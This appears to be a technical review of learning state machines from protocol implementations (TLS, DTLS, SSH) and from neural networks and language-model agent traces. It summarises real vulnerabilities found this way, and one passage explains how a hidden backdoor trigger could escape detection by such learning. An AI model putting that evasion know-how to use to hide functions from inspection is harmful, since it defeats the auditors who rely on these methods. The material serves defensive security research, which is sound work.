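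A black-box learner can waste effort on the RSA BSAFE server, which stops reading messages after it sends an alert, although the connection still looks open from outside. The learner keeps trying combinations of messages that the server will never read. StateInspector detects the partial shutdown directly and stops exploring that branch.

Memory is even more useful for finding deep states. StateInspector learned the toy protocol with the twelve-message backdoor in 149 queries. In an earlier version of the paper, McMahon Stone and colleagues report that the black-box learner found the backdoor after about 360,000 queries but had not finished after a million. They also planted a backdoor in OpenSSL that opened after five unexpected messages. With 21 possible messages, there are about four million sequences of five. StateInspector found this backdoor in under two hours with about 1,200 queries,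 while the black-box learner had not found it after three days and about 100,000 queries.

These comparisons favour StateInspector, but its models also rest on assumptions. It looks for the state in the heap, one of the areas where programs store data, and could confuse states if a program kept the relevant values elsewhere. Where the black-box learner hadn't finished, the researchers compared StateInspector's models of GnuTLS and WolfSSL with the source code. They had no source code for RSA BSAFE, so they instead tested every path to a depth of three for the core messages, but even this was too much work for the extended messages. Another Wi-Fi program, Hostapd, checks a counter that keeps rising, so no finite machine describes it exactly. The researchers had to stop both learners early.

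Whenever the black-box learner finished, it produced the same machine as StateInspector. The wrong machine in this comparison came from an earlier black-box study of TLS by Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll, and the mapper caused the error. If the mapper sent two opening messages to OpenSSL 1.0.1g, it calculated the encryption key using a random number from the first, while the server used the one from the second. The two sides could then no longer communicate, so the learned model showed the server in an error state. De Ruiter and Poll acknowledged the problem. McMahon Stone and colleagues could see from the server's memory that it was not in an error state. More conformance tests would not have revealed the mistake, because every test goes through the same mapper.

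## What unexpected behaviour have learned state machines revealed?

Learned state machines have exposed serious flaws in widely used programs that seemed to work correctly. In everyday use, each side of a network connection sends its messages in the expected order, so nobody sees what happens when a message arrives too early, arrives twice or is missing. A learner tries these cases systematically. An odd state in the model may reveal a flaw, but it may also come from a mistake in the mapper or from a hypothesis that is still wrong. Even if the system does behave that way, the behaviour may be harmless.

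### Four ways to find a surprise

The most direct way to find unexpected behaviour in a learned state machine is to read its diagram. A security protocol has few legitimate routes from the first message to the exchange of data, so a reader can trace each route in the diagram and check whether it belongs. De Ruiter and Poll did this for TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015). They looked for unexpected routes, unnecessary states, and odd responses, such as a decryption error when both sides should have the right keys. They found these easy to spot, but their server models had only 6 to 16 states. In *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations* (2023), Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues worked with models of up to several hundred states and found mistakes that earlier researchers had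 missed when reading the diagrams by eye.

Comparing the model with the protocol's standard is more systematic. Most standards are English prose, so someone first has to turn the text into a reference machine or a list of rules. Benjamin Beurdouche and colleagues, who studied TLS at the same time as de Ruiter and Poll, built a reference machine by hand and derived their tests from it. Comparison with a complete reference machine can in principle reveal any deviation, but Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues warn that the causes can be hard to diagnose and that one mistake can hide another. The standard may also be ambiguous. One TLS server that de Ruiter and Poll examined, nqsb-TLS, announces its switch to encryption one message earlier than all the others, and they attribute this to the standard's wording, which allows both readings.

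Researchers don't need a reference if they compare implementations with each other. A program searches for input sequences on which two learned machines give different outputs, and a person then works out which machine is wrong, if either is. This approach can't find a mistake that all the implementations share, and it can produce a long list of trivial differences. No two of the TLS implementations in de Ruiter and Poll's study had the same state machine, but many of the differences were only in the choice of error message.

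Model checking searches the whole machine for a path that breaks a stated rule, and it can handle combinations of machines too large to draw. In *Combining Model Learning and Model Checking to Analyze TCP Implementations*, Fiterău-Broştean, Janssen and Vaandrager learned separate models of TCP clients and servers, then used model checking to explore all the ways that, for example, a Linux client and a Windows server could interact. They found several departures from the TCP standard among the Linux, Windows and FreeBSD implementations.

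### An extra path in Java's TLS library

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on encryption keys. Each side then sends a ChangeCipherSpec message to announce that it will encrypt everything it sends from then on. Next, it sends a Finished message, which lets the other side check that nobody has tampered with the handshake. The server should accept application data, such as a request for a web page, only after these steps.

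De Ruiter and Poll used LearnLib to learn state machines for the server side of nine TLS implementations, some of them in several versions. The state machine for Java's standard TLS library has the expected path from the initial state to the exchange of application data, but it also has another path to that exchange without the client's ChangeCipherSpec message.

On this extra path, the server encrypts the data it sends but accepts unencrypted data from the client. The applications at both ends would treat the connection as secure, although anyone who intercepted the traffic could read or alter the client's data. Tests with a normal client would never reveal the problem, because a normal client always sends the message that this path omits. The library's client software had a related flaw that could bypass both the encryption and the check of the server's identity.

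Beurdouche and colleagues independently found the same flaw. Oracle, which maintains Java, released a fix in January 2015, and de Ruiter and Poll confirmed the fix by learning a model of the new version. The old and new models both have nine states, so comparing only their sizes would not have revealed the change.

The diagram for GnuTLS contained extra states that duplicated part of the handshake. The server entered them if it received a heartbeat, a message that normally keeps an idle connection open. This path ended in an error, so a reader could easily have dismissed it. The source code showed that a heartbeat erased the server's record of the earlier handshake messages, which it needed for the final check against tampering. An attacker could have used this to push the connection towards weaker encryption, though de Ruiter and Poll thought this might be hard. The corrected version had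 7 states instead of 12.

The state machine learned from OpenSSL 1.0.1j had only one path to application data. But sending another ChangeCipherSpec after a completed handshake led to a state in which the server answered every message with the same decryption error. De Ruiter and Poll investigated and found that the server had begun to use the same keys in both directions, which it should never do. The developers fixed this in the next version.

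Finding these flaws took modest computing time, between six minutes and about eight hours to learn each server's state machine. De Ruiter and Poll stopped extending a test sequence once the server had closed the connection, which cut the number of tests for one server from 68,578 to 4,126.

### Checking a suspicion on the real system

Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed a method called black-box checking in 1999. It combines learning, model checking and testing, and it applies the rules to every hypothesis instead of waiting for the last one:

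1. The learner proposes a hypothesis, and a model checker searches it for a path that breaks a rule.
2. If there is such a path, the tester runs its inputs on the real system. If the system gives the predicted outputs, the violation is real. If it doesn't, the hypothesis was wrong, and the learner uses the sequence as a counterexample.
3. If the hypothesis breaks no rule, conformance testing begins, and any counterexample leads to a new hypothesis and another check.

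Suppose a turnstile's arm must never turn twice without a coin in between. An early, mistaken hypothesis might say that one coin unlocks the turnstile for good. The model checker would then report coin, push, push as a violation. The real device blocks the second push, so the report is a false alarm, but it gives the learner a useful counterexample. Once the learner has found the three-state machine, the model checker reports coin, coin, push, push, and the real arm does turn twice in a row. The station manager may not consider this a fault, since the passenger has paid for both turns.

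*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, December 2025) was the first published systematic test of how quickly this method finds violations. The team took 77 state machines that earlier researchers had learned from Bluetooth chips, SSH and DTLS software, and ASML's controllers, and simulated each one as a black box. All the rules were safety properties, so a single finite sequence was enough to show a violation. The team used L# as the learner, generated conformance tests with the method that had worked on the printer controller, and ran each experiment 50 times with different random choices.

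Where the complete machine could be learned, black-box checking found a violation with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed by the usual approach, which checks only the final model. It needed 27.2% of the learning queries but 1.9% of the conformance tests. Most of the reduction therefore came from skipping the long search for the last few differences between the model and the system, which often have nothing to do with the rule being checked.

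The method also found violations when it could not learn the complete machine. One of the ASML models has 3,966 states, but hypotheses with an average of 29 states were enough to find all five of the rules it breaks. For a DTLS client with 387 states, hypotheses with an average of 17 states exposed all nine violations. Across all the ASML models, Pellen and colleagues found 94% of the violations.

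Black-box checking also outperformed tests that a program generated from the rules alone, without learning a model. For 27 known violations, the program could run ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. It found 19 of the violations at least once in 50 attempts, and only seven of them every time. Black-box checking found all 27 in every attempt. The comparison may favour black-box checking somewhat, because test length depended on the size of the rule instead of the size of the system, so some tests may have been too short to reach violations that occur only after many steps.

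Pellen and colleagues used simulated systems, which were fast and noise-free and had known violations. But if the original researchers missed a state when they learned a model, that state was missing from the simulated system too. The results therefore show how efficiently the method finds violations of known rules, but not what share of a real program's flaws it would find.

### A catalogue of known mistakes

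DTLS is a variant of TLS for connections that can lose or reorder messages. Many small connected devices use it, as do video calls in web browsers. In *Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing* (2020), Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues learned models of 13 server implementations from ten vendors and found four serious vulnerabilities and several less serious bugs.

The DTLS diagrams were harder to read than those for TLS. An unexpected message in DTLS may have arrived late, so most servers carry on after receiving one, and a handshake can restart in the middle and still succeed. A correct DTLS server therefore has many more paths than a TLS server.

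The most serious flaw was again in Java's library. A client could log in with someone's certificate without proving that it held the matching private key. The same flaw affected the library's TLS software, which some websites use for smart-card logins. Two other implementations, Scandium and PionDTLS, accepted unencrypted data that they should have rejected. The developers confirmed all the security problems and took countermeasures.

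In a 2023 study, Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues automated the reading of learned models. They described each kind of mistake, such as a login that skips a required proof, as a small automaton that accepts exactly the message sequences containing that mistake. A program combines this automaton with the learned model to produce sequences that both allow. It then runs them on the real system, shortest first, until one demonstrates the mistake or the program reaches a limit.

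The researchers first wrote 15 patterns for the problems reported in 2020 and applied them to the original models. The program found all 22 known vulnerabilities and bugs and produced a working demonstration of each. It also found problems that people had missed, including some of a kind that the earlier researchers had described in one server but overlooked in another. For one older version of Scandium, the model matched a pattern, which would have looked like another bug if the program hadn't tried and failed to reproduce the mistake on the real server.

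The same method found 11 bugs in three servers for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Seven were already known from older versions. After two days, learning had finished for only one server, but the unfinished models were still good enough for choosing what to test.

### A safety rule that seven servers broke

SSH allows some optional messages during the handshake. In 2024, researchers described the Terrapin attack, which exploited this allowance to delete messages from the start of an encrypted connection without either side noticing. OpenSSH's developers responded with strict key exchange, a rule that any unnecessary message during the handshake must end the connection. A server can break this rule undetected for years, because a normal client never sends such a message once both sides have agreed to the rule.

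*Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten servers enforced strict key exchange. Earlier SSH studies had left optional messages out of the alphabet because they can be repeated endlessly and make the model too large. Strict key exchange should cut this repetition short, so Bäumer and colleagues could use an alphabet of 94 symbols that included optional messages, messages that only a server should send, and undefined messages.

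They concentrated the tests on small departures from a correct handshake. The tester inserted up to two extra messages at every possible position. If the alphabet has A symbols and the correct handshake has F messages, the number of test sequences is

1 + A(F + 1) + A²(F + 2)(F + 1)/2.

With A = 94 and F = 4, this gives 133,011 sequences, many of which need no new query because their answers are already cached. On one version of OpenSSH, this method took under four minutes, while random sequences took 53. Both found the same six states of the key exchange, but this method was less thorough in testing what happens after the handshake.

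Bäumer and colleagues learned 33 state machines, because the servers support different methods of exchanging keys and each method has its own handshake. Seven of the ten servers broke the rule. In most cases they found no practical attack, but two servers had critical vulnerabilities:

- In Tectia SSH, an attacker who controlled the network and had an account on the server could cause another user to be logged in to the attacker's account, and then see what that user typed.
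- In the SSH server of Erlang, a platform common in telecommunications equipment, anyone who could reach the server could run commands on it without logging in. This flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

If a server ignores a message, the diagram shows a loop from a state back to itself. In the Erlang diagram, a message that should be possible only after login led to a different state, and another message led back. This suggested that the server was processing the messages instead of discarding them. Because the server sent no immediate reply, the diagram couldn't show what the messages did. Bäumer and colleagues discovered the consequence only by examining the server further. The vendors of both servers have issued updates.

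### Harmless oddities and dangerous flaws

All these studies took place in laboratories, where researchers could choose the software and adjust the equipment. In *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) learned models of servers on the open internet. They started with 7,337 domains whose owners invite security testing and obtained models for 1,304.

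To avoid disrupting the servers, the researchers paused for at least 1.5 seconds after each connection, which made every query slow. A cache and rules for skipping pointless queries helped a great deal. In a laboratory trial, the rules reduced the number of connections for the smallest alphabet from 140,707 to 2,447. Learning failed for some domains because they didn't offer TLS at the usual address. In most of the other failures, learning exceeded its time limit, often because the answers kept changing, which can happen when several machines with different software share one address.

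There were too many models to read by eye: 1,304, with up to 39 states each. A program marked the paths that the TLS standards allow, then reported transitions that left these paths without ending the connection and transitions that rejoined them. Researchers investigated the reports by hand. The table lists some of the deviations.

| What the servers did | Domains | Assessment by Maehren and colleagues |
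|---|---|---|
| Ignored a stray ChangeCipherSpec after a TLS 1.2 handshake | 396 | breaks the standard, but not a vulnerability |
| Accepted application data during the handshake without replying | 43 | apparently discarded, but they can't rule out a risk |
| Left an opening message out of the final check against tampering | 11 | vulnerability |
| Reacted differently to different errors in encrypted messages | 2 | vulnerability that could expose encrypted data |

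The most common deviations were the least dangerous. This may partly reflect the sample, since owners who invite security testing have probably fixed the more obvious flaws. The sample also leaves out the servers that were hardest to learn. The vulnerability in the 11 domains came from a single product, Citrix NetScaler. It can be useful to test servers in operation, because a laboratory study of open-source libraries would not have included this product.

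A program can detect a deviation, but people have to decide how serious it is. Someone who knows the protocol must judge whether the standard forbids the behaviour. Someone with access to the tested program's code may then have to find out whether an attacker could use it, which Maehren and colleagues usually couldn't do from outside. They also had to watch for their own errors, because a bug in their mapper had added redundant states to 43 of the models.

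The developer may know that a deviation is deliberate. Dropbear, a small SSH server, allows a client to log in without first sending a request that the standard calls for. Its lead developer told Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues that this was intentional, because the request makes no difference to the session. When a message breaks strict key exchange, Bitvise, another SSH server, records the violation and disconnects only at the end of the handshake. This adds states to the diagram and departs from the rule as written, but Bäumer and colleagues accept it as equally secure. For the intrusion detector, an expert on the network it protected made the judgement.

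De Ruiter and Poll take a stricter view, arguing that developers of security software should remove all superfluous behaviour, even if no one can see how to exploit it. By that standard, more than a third of the 1,304 domains would need changes, since 465 of them ignored at least some unexpected messages. Many owners would find these changes hard to justify. But the history of SSH supports the stricter view. Tolerating optional messages was permitted and seemed harmless until the Terrapin attack exploited it, so whether behaviour is judged harmless depends on the attacks known at the time.

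### What escapes discovery

A learner can't find behaviour that its alphabet doesn't cover. De Ruiter and Poll acknowledge that their method would have missed Heartbleed, a flaw that leaked the memory of OpenSSL servers, even though their alphabet included heartbeat messages. Their mapper sent only well-formed heartbeats, but Heartbleed required a malformed one. The method tests the order of messages and reveals little about mistakes in reading their contents. For several OpenSSL versions, De Ruiter and Poll had to remove heartbeats from the alphabet because the server saved them up during the handshake and answered them afterwards. Each additional heartbeat created a new state, so the model would have been infinite.

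The outputs in the alphabet matter as much as the inputs. Maehren and colleagues recorded how each server closed its connection as well as the messages it sent, because earlier research had shown that some encryption flaws are visible only in how the connection closes. A study using the default settings could also have missed some of the flaws in Java's DTLS software, because they appeared only when the server required a certificate from the client.

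Methods that filter out noise can also remove real behaviour. When a server gave conflicting answers, Maehren and colleagues repeated the query seven times and kept the most common answer, and Bäumer and colleagues used 13 repetitions. This is a sensible way to handle network delays, but if a server skips a security check once in every hundred connections, a majority vote will almost always discard the evidence.

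Some behaviour can be triggered using only inputs in the alphabet, but needs a very long sequence of them. De Ruiter and Poll give the example of a backdoor that opens after the same message has arrived 100 times. Their tests looked for at most two states beyond those in the hypothesis, so they would have missed it. A tester who suspected such a backdoor could easily check for it by repeating each message 100 times and then seeing whether the server behaved differently.

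A secret sequence, even a short one, is much harder to find when the server, like the combination lock, gives no sign that a partial sequence is correct. With 60 symbols, there are about 6 × 10¹⁷ sequences of ten messages, and trying them all with a 1.5-second pause after each attempt would take about 29 billion years. If the server responded differently after each correct message, the learner could find the sequence one step at a time, with at most 60 attempts per step.

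Someone who hides a function can exploit all these limits. The trigger could be a secret number in an otherwise ordinary message, which the mapper would almost certainly never produce. It could also be a date or a particular sender's address, neither of which is normally in the alphabet. The function could also copy data to a hidden file without changing the server's replies. In that case, the learned machine could be correct for every input sequence and still contain no trace of the function.

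## Can a state machine stand in for a neural network?

A recurrent neural network, like a state machine, reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. If h is the hidden state and x is the next symbol, the new hidden state is g(h, x), where training has fixed the function g. The transition function δ of a finite automaton has the same form. The network uses another function to turn the hidden state into an answer, such as accept or reject. The main difference is that a finite automaton has a limited number of states, while a hidden state may consist of hundreds of numbers, each with a vast range of possible values.

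In practice, a network may use only a few kinds of hidden state. Weiss (2021) cites Cleeremans et al. (1989) for the observation that when a simple recurrent network learns a regular language, its hidden states form clusters that resemble the states of an automaton for that language.

Recurrent networks are also easy to query. An experimenter can reset one by restoring its initial hidden state, and the same sequence always produces the same output. If the training data already consist of symbols, nobody has to write a mapper. But there is no specification to compare the network with. Even if it classifies every sequence in a large test set correctly, its designers don't know what rule it follows on other sequences.

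### Searching the hidden states

Early extraction methods read the automaton directly from the hidden states. In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles divided the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as a possible state. They demonstrated this on networks whose hidden states had eight numbers. With 50 numbers, even two intervals each give 2⁵⁰ combinations. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tried the method on larger networks. It had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states.

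Weiss and colleagues used L* instead and examined the hidden states only to answer equivalence queries. Their algorithm divides the hidden states into a few regions, which gives a rough automaton to compare with the L* hypothesis. If the two classify a sequence differently, the algorithm runs it on the network to check them. If the hypothesis is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample, and if the rough automaton is wrong, the algorithm splits one of its regions and compares again. Because every counterexample has been checked on the network, L* never adds a state that the network's behaviour doesn't require.

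The method did well on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s that have served as a benchmark since 1982. It recovered the intended automaton from each of seven trained networks in under two seconds.

A harder task was recognising balanced parentheses, where every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one and letters can appear anywhere. The networks had correctly classified a training set of about 44,600 sequences, with up to 11 levels of nesting. Each hypothesis was correct up to a certain depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The method reached a depth of eight within the 400-second limit. When random sequences replaced the internal check, L* reached only two or three. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced sequence that the network wrongly accepted.

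Another network was trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses and reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences. The test score was misleading, because within seconds the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. However, the method did not produce a usable surrogate. The machine it proposed after three minutes had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training data. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned.

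### Using only the network's answers

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, treated the network as a black box. They answered equivalence queries by running random sequences, which gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box*, explains that L* might never finish because the network may not match any finite automaton exactly. His version stops when the hypothesis has too many states or a query becomes too long.

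A hypothesis that stops this way has failed its last equivalence test, but Mayr shows that the failed test is still informative. Suppose that k of r random sequences revealed a difference. With confidence 1 − δ, the hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε* of sequences from the same distribution, where

ε* = (ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k),

and C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. For example, three differences in 199 tests give an ε* of about 0.087 when δ is 0.05. The hypothesis was wrong on 1.5% of the tests, and the guarantee allows for up to 8.7%.

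In one experiment, a network disagreed with the automaton behind its training data on 43% of test sequences. Mayr ran the extraction 20 times with a limit of ten states, which every run exceeded. The runs produced six different machines with 11 to 13 states, each of which disagreed with the network on less than 5% of test sequences. The network had evidently learned something close to a simple language, though not the intended one. The smallest exact machine for a system is unique, but these results show that extraction can produce different machines when learning stops early.

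### Counterexamples to accepted machines

*Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) applies conformance testing to networks. Like random sequences, these tests need only the network's outputs, but they also use what has been learned so far. They return to states already in the hypothesis and explore new paths from there.

*Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes the experiments in full. The networks had two layers of 50 units and classified all their training and validation data correctly. Each extraction had a limit of 500 seconds. The table lists the number of states in the machine each method returned for the Tomita grammars.

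| Grammar | Internal check (Weiss and colleagues) | Random sequences (as in Mayr and Yovine) | Tests guided by the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Because L* never adds unneeded states, a larger machine means the tests found more of the network's real behaviour. For most of the grammars, the internal check accepted the automaton that had generated the training data, as if the network had learned its task perfectly. But for every grammar except the fourth, the guided tests found sequences that the network misclassified. Grammar 7 needs five states, so the two-state machine that the internal check accepted was too small even for the intended language. Weiss and colleagues had seen their method accept a two-state machine too early in one of their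 own experiments.

In a separate experiment on grammar 3, the guided tests took 1,428 attempts to refute the intended five-state machine. They then refuted each new hypothesis within 124 attempts, and often within 15, because every mistake by the network added states from which to search for more mistakes. Random sequences took 33,929 attempts to refute the same five-state machine, and they found no more counterexamples once the hypothesis had 46 states.

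Muškardin concludes that the largest machines are the most accurate. They do capture more of the network's behaviour, but the figure of 33,929 suggests that the five-state machine was wrong on only about one random sequence in tens of thousands. A reader who wants to know how the network handles typical input would probably learn more from five states and a list of exceptions than from 3,945 states. The exceptions matter more to someone who relies on the network to reject bad input, because an attacker could use them.

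With balanced parentheses, random sampling accepted a machine after finding only two counterexamples, although it was set to give 99% confidence that the machine was wrong on at most 0.1% of sequences. Guided tests then found another counterexample after about 166 attempts on average. A variant that favours inputs expected to change the hypothesis's state needed between 1 and 14 attempts. Random sampling probably did poorly because the alphabet has 26 letters and only two parentheses. A random sequence of 12 symbols contains fewer than one parenthesis on average, so random tests hardly ever try nested ones. The guided tests also found counterexamples to a machine that the internal check had accepted, each time within five seconds.

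### Transformers in a competition

Methods that divide up a recurrent network's hidden states don't carry over directly to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because a transformer has no hidden state that it updates from one symbol to the next, but black-box methods work on transformers without change. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning approach in a competition where entrants had to imitate trained recurrent networks and transformers without knowing their tasks.

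Of the 11 networks that gave yes-or-no answers, five behaved like automata with two to nine states. Another matched an 18-state machine on all but 0.0002% of unseen sequences, though stronger tests found many counterexamples. The team found no finite machine for three networks, but the approximations they got by stopping learning early were wrong on no more than 0.014% of sequences. For another network, a 200-state machine had an error rate of 0.12%, and increasing it to 7,708 states reduced the error only to 0.075%. The team found no meaningful structure in the last network, and longer learning didn't improve the model.

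For networks that output probabilities, the team grouped the outputs into 10 to 200 ranges and learned Moore machines with 55 to 1,412 states. The errors were tiny, but a machine with hundreds of states is more useful as a fast substitute than as an explanation.

*Building a finite state automaton for physical processes using queries and counterexamples*, a master's thesis, applies the method of Weiss and colleagues to networks trained on continuous data, including sine waves and simulated pressure in a drilling well. The competition supplied ready-made symbols, but here the data first had to be divided into intervals. The extracted automata were small but generally performed worse than the networks, and the gap grew as the number of intervals increased.

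### Why nesting defeats a finite machine

Some networks have no exact finite machine, so better tests would not find one. For example, a network that correctly recognises balanced brackets at every depth has to distinguish every possible number of open brackets, which no finite machine can do. The turnstile with unlimited credits has no exact finite machine for the same reason.

A finite machine can still be exact up to a chosen depth. With one kind of bracket and a maximum depth of d, it needs d + 2 states: one for each depth from 0 to d, and one for sequences that are already invalid. This is why each counterexample in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues added one level of nesting. With two kinds of bracket, the machine must also track the order in which they were opened, and the number of states rises to 2^(d+1). For a depth of ten, that is 2,048 states instead of 12.

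Like a finite state machine, a recurrent network on a real computer can't count forever, because it stores its hidden state in a fixed number of bits. But a hidden state made of 50 numbers of 32 bits each can take 2¹⁶⁰⁰ values, so a state machine that matches the network exactly could be far too large to learn or read.

### Learning a grammar from a transformer

A grammar can describe unlimited nesting with a few rules. The most suitable kind for brackets is a visibly pushdown grammar, in which every symbol has a fixed role of opening a level, closing one or doing neither. A well-matched sequence can then be drawn as a tree in which each opening bracket has two branches, one for its contents and one that begins with the matching closing bracket. The tree's shape records the nesting, so an automaton that reads trees doesn't have to count levels, and a version of L* can learn such an automaton.

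In 2021, Benoît Barbot and colleagues used this idea to learn grammars from recurrent networks, but their equivalence check searched the network's hidden states. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) replaces that search with random trees, so its method needs only yes-or-no answers from the network and also works on transformers.

The earlier learner treated every ill-matched sequence as rejected, without querying the network. In da Silva and Yovine's version, the learner queries the network on these sequences too and uses the responses to build a larger tree automaton. Each ill-matched sequence that the network accepts proves that no visibly pushdown grammar with that alphabet describes the network exactly.

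| System tested | Queries with ill-matched sequences | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 15 systems that follow such a grammar | 24,228 | 0 |
| Artificial system that also accepts one extra closing bracket at the start | 8,576 | 1,777 |
| Transformer trained on balanced brackets | 12,001 | 9,535 |

Both the old and the new learner recovered the grammar of balanced brackets from the transformer. This grammar shows only that the network accepts the sequences it should. With only one pair of brackets and no other symbols, every well-matched sequence is in the language, so a network that accepted everything would give the same grammar. The 9,535 witnesses show that this transformer also accepts many sequences it should reject, some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones.

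The witnesses can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the proportion of ill-matched sequences the transformer accepts depends on which ones the learner happens to try. The same transformer accepted 79% in the longer run, but only 33 of 78, or 42%, when da Silva and Yovine recorded the answers without letting the learner use them. As they point out, estimating how often the network departs from its grammar would require a separate random sample of ill-matched sequences, which they do not report for the transformer.

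### Policies that play games and control machines

A network can also learn to act through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. A policy with memory suits a state machine well. Its inputs are observations, such as frames of a video game, and its outputs are actions.

Anurag Koul, Alan Fern and Sam Greydanus converted recurrent policies to Moore machines in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018). They trained small networks to compress the policy's memory and observations into short binary codes, then inserted these networks into the policy. The codes that occurred became the states and input symbols of a Moore machine, which they reduced to its smallest equivalent. They applied the method to six Atari games, for which nobody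 knew in advance what the machines should look like, and found that some policies made no significant use of their memory.

Danesh and colleagues re-examined such machines in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020). The conversion doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, and further training can help the compressed network imitate the original more closely. The method is not black-box, because it needs access to the policy's memory and changes the network before extracting the machine.

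Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extracted state machines from recorded observations and actions alone. In their tasks, the agent sees only part of its situation and has to remember earlier observations. They used ALERGIA to merge the recordings into controllers, which are state machines that choose actions, possibly with fixed probabilities. Because the rules of each simulated task were known, a model checker could calculate a controller's average reward, or return, but they had to estimate the network's return from simulations.

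The table shows results averaged over ten runs. Scores are the probability of success for the last three tasks and total reward for the others. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Possible observations | Return of the network | Return of the ALERGIA controller | Memory states in the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 22 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 20 |
| rocks-16 | 2,700 | −48.17 | −51.49 | 6 |
| network-3-8-20 | 2,200 | −7.36 | −8.07 | 5 |
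| network-5-10-8 | 3,700 | −12.56 | −13.76 | 11 |
| intercept-16 | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 6 |
| evade-n17 | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 5 |

The controllers lost from 0 to about 10% of the return. Hudák and colleagues also trained a second type of surrogate, a neural network whose memory is limited to a set number of states. With only three states, it came closer to the original on the rocks and network tasks and did about as well on the others.

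A machine with few memory states can still be large, because its action can depend on the current observation as well as its memory. With four memory states and 158,000 possible observations, the controller for the evade task could need up to 632,000 entries, too many for anyone to read without an abstraction that groups the observations.

The losses were greater when one policy had to handle many versions of a task. On a large obstacle-avoidance task, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. To test the cause, Hudák and colleagues removed the limit on the surrogate's memory and kept the rest of its design. The surrogate's return then matched the network's, so the memory limit had caused the gap, rather than a failure to imitate.

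### Similar scores, different decisions

A controller can match a network's return without making the same decisions. In a maze with two equally short routes to the exit, a network that always turns left at the first junction and a controller that always turns right earn the same reward, but anyone who uses the controller to predict the network's route will be wrong every time. A controller can also agree with the network on 999 decisions out of 1,000 and still lose most of the reward if the remaining decision sends it over a cliff.

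Hudák and colleagues fit their controllers to the network's recorded actions but judge fidelity mainly by the return. This suits their purpose, which is to replace the network with the controller and verify its performance. A better test of whether the controller explains the network would be to give both the same histories and measure how often they choose the same action or, if they choose at random, how closely their probabilities match. The histories should include unusual ones, since policies that agree in ordinary play may differ elsewhere.

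A higher score can even indicate lower fidelity, as when the automata extracted in the thesis on physical processes outperformed the networks they came from.

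## What do learned state machines show about language-model agents?

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a search or a command. Other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. The software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, determines which tools the model can use and how the results reach it. A run can take dozens of steps, and two runs on the same task may go quite differently.

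A state machine learned from an agent's runs describes the sequence of actions and the environment's replies. It leaves out the model's written reasoning and the numbers inside the network. It can show that an agent keeps searching after finding what it needs, but not why. It describes the combined behavior of the model, the harness and the test environment, because all three affect the recorded sequence.

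Three approaches from 2026 learn such machines passively, from recorded runs. All three count how often each transition occurs, because the agent's choices vary. They differ in how they choose the symbols and in how much of the past a state can represent.

### Turning commands and replies into symbols

An agent's log needs a lot of processing before it can supply a usable alphabet for a state machine. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which describes a tool for drawing coding agents' runs as graphs, reports an average of 35,664 lines per run. Few of those lines would recur exactly, so a learner that used them as symbols would find almost nothing to merge.

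The simplest remedy is a set of hand-written rules. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) label each message with the name of the tool it calls or, if it calls none, with the sender's role and the type of content. For one coding agent, they sorted 175 different commands into seven categories. In *ProbGuard* (2025), experts instead choose yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety, and each combination of answers is a state. For a household robot, the conditions might include whether a fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) groups steps automatically by the similarity of their text. This takes little enough computation to work on millions of steps, but he warns that long blocks of code can distort the groups.

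Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, give the job to a language model, which works in three stages:

1. It reads the interactions from all the runs and proposes categories. An action category says what the agent did and, where useful, to what. A reply category says how valuable the reply was and what it concerned, for example "discovery" or "error".
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing, because the first stage produces many near-duplicates.
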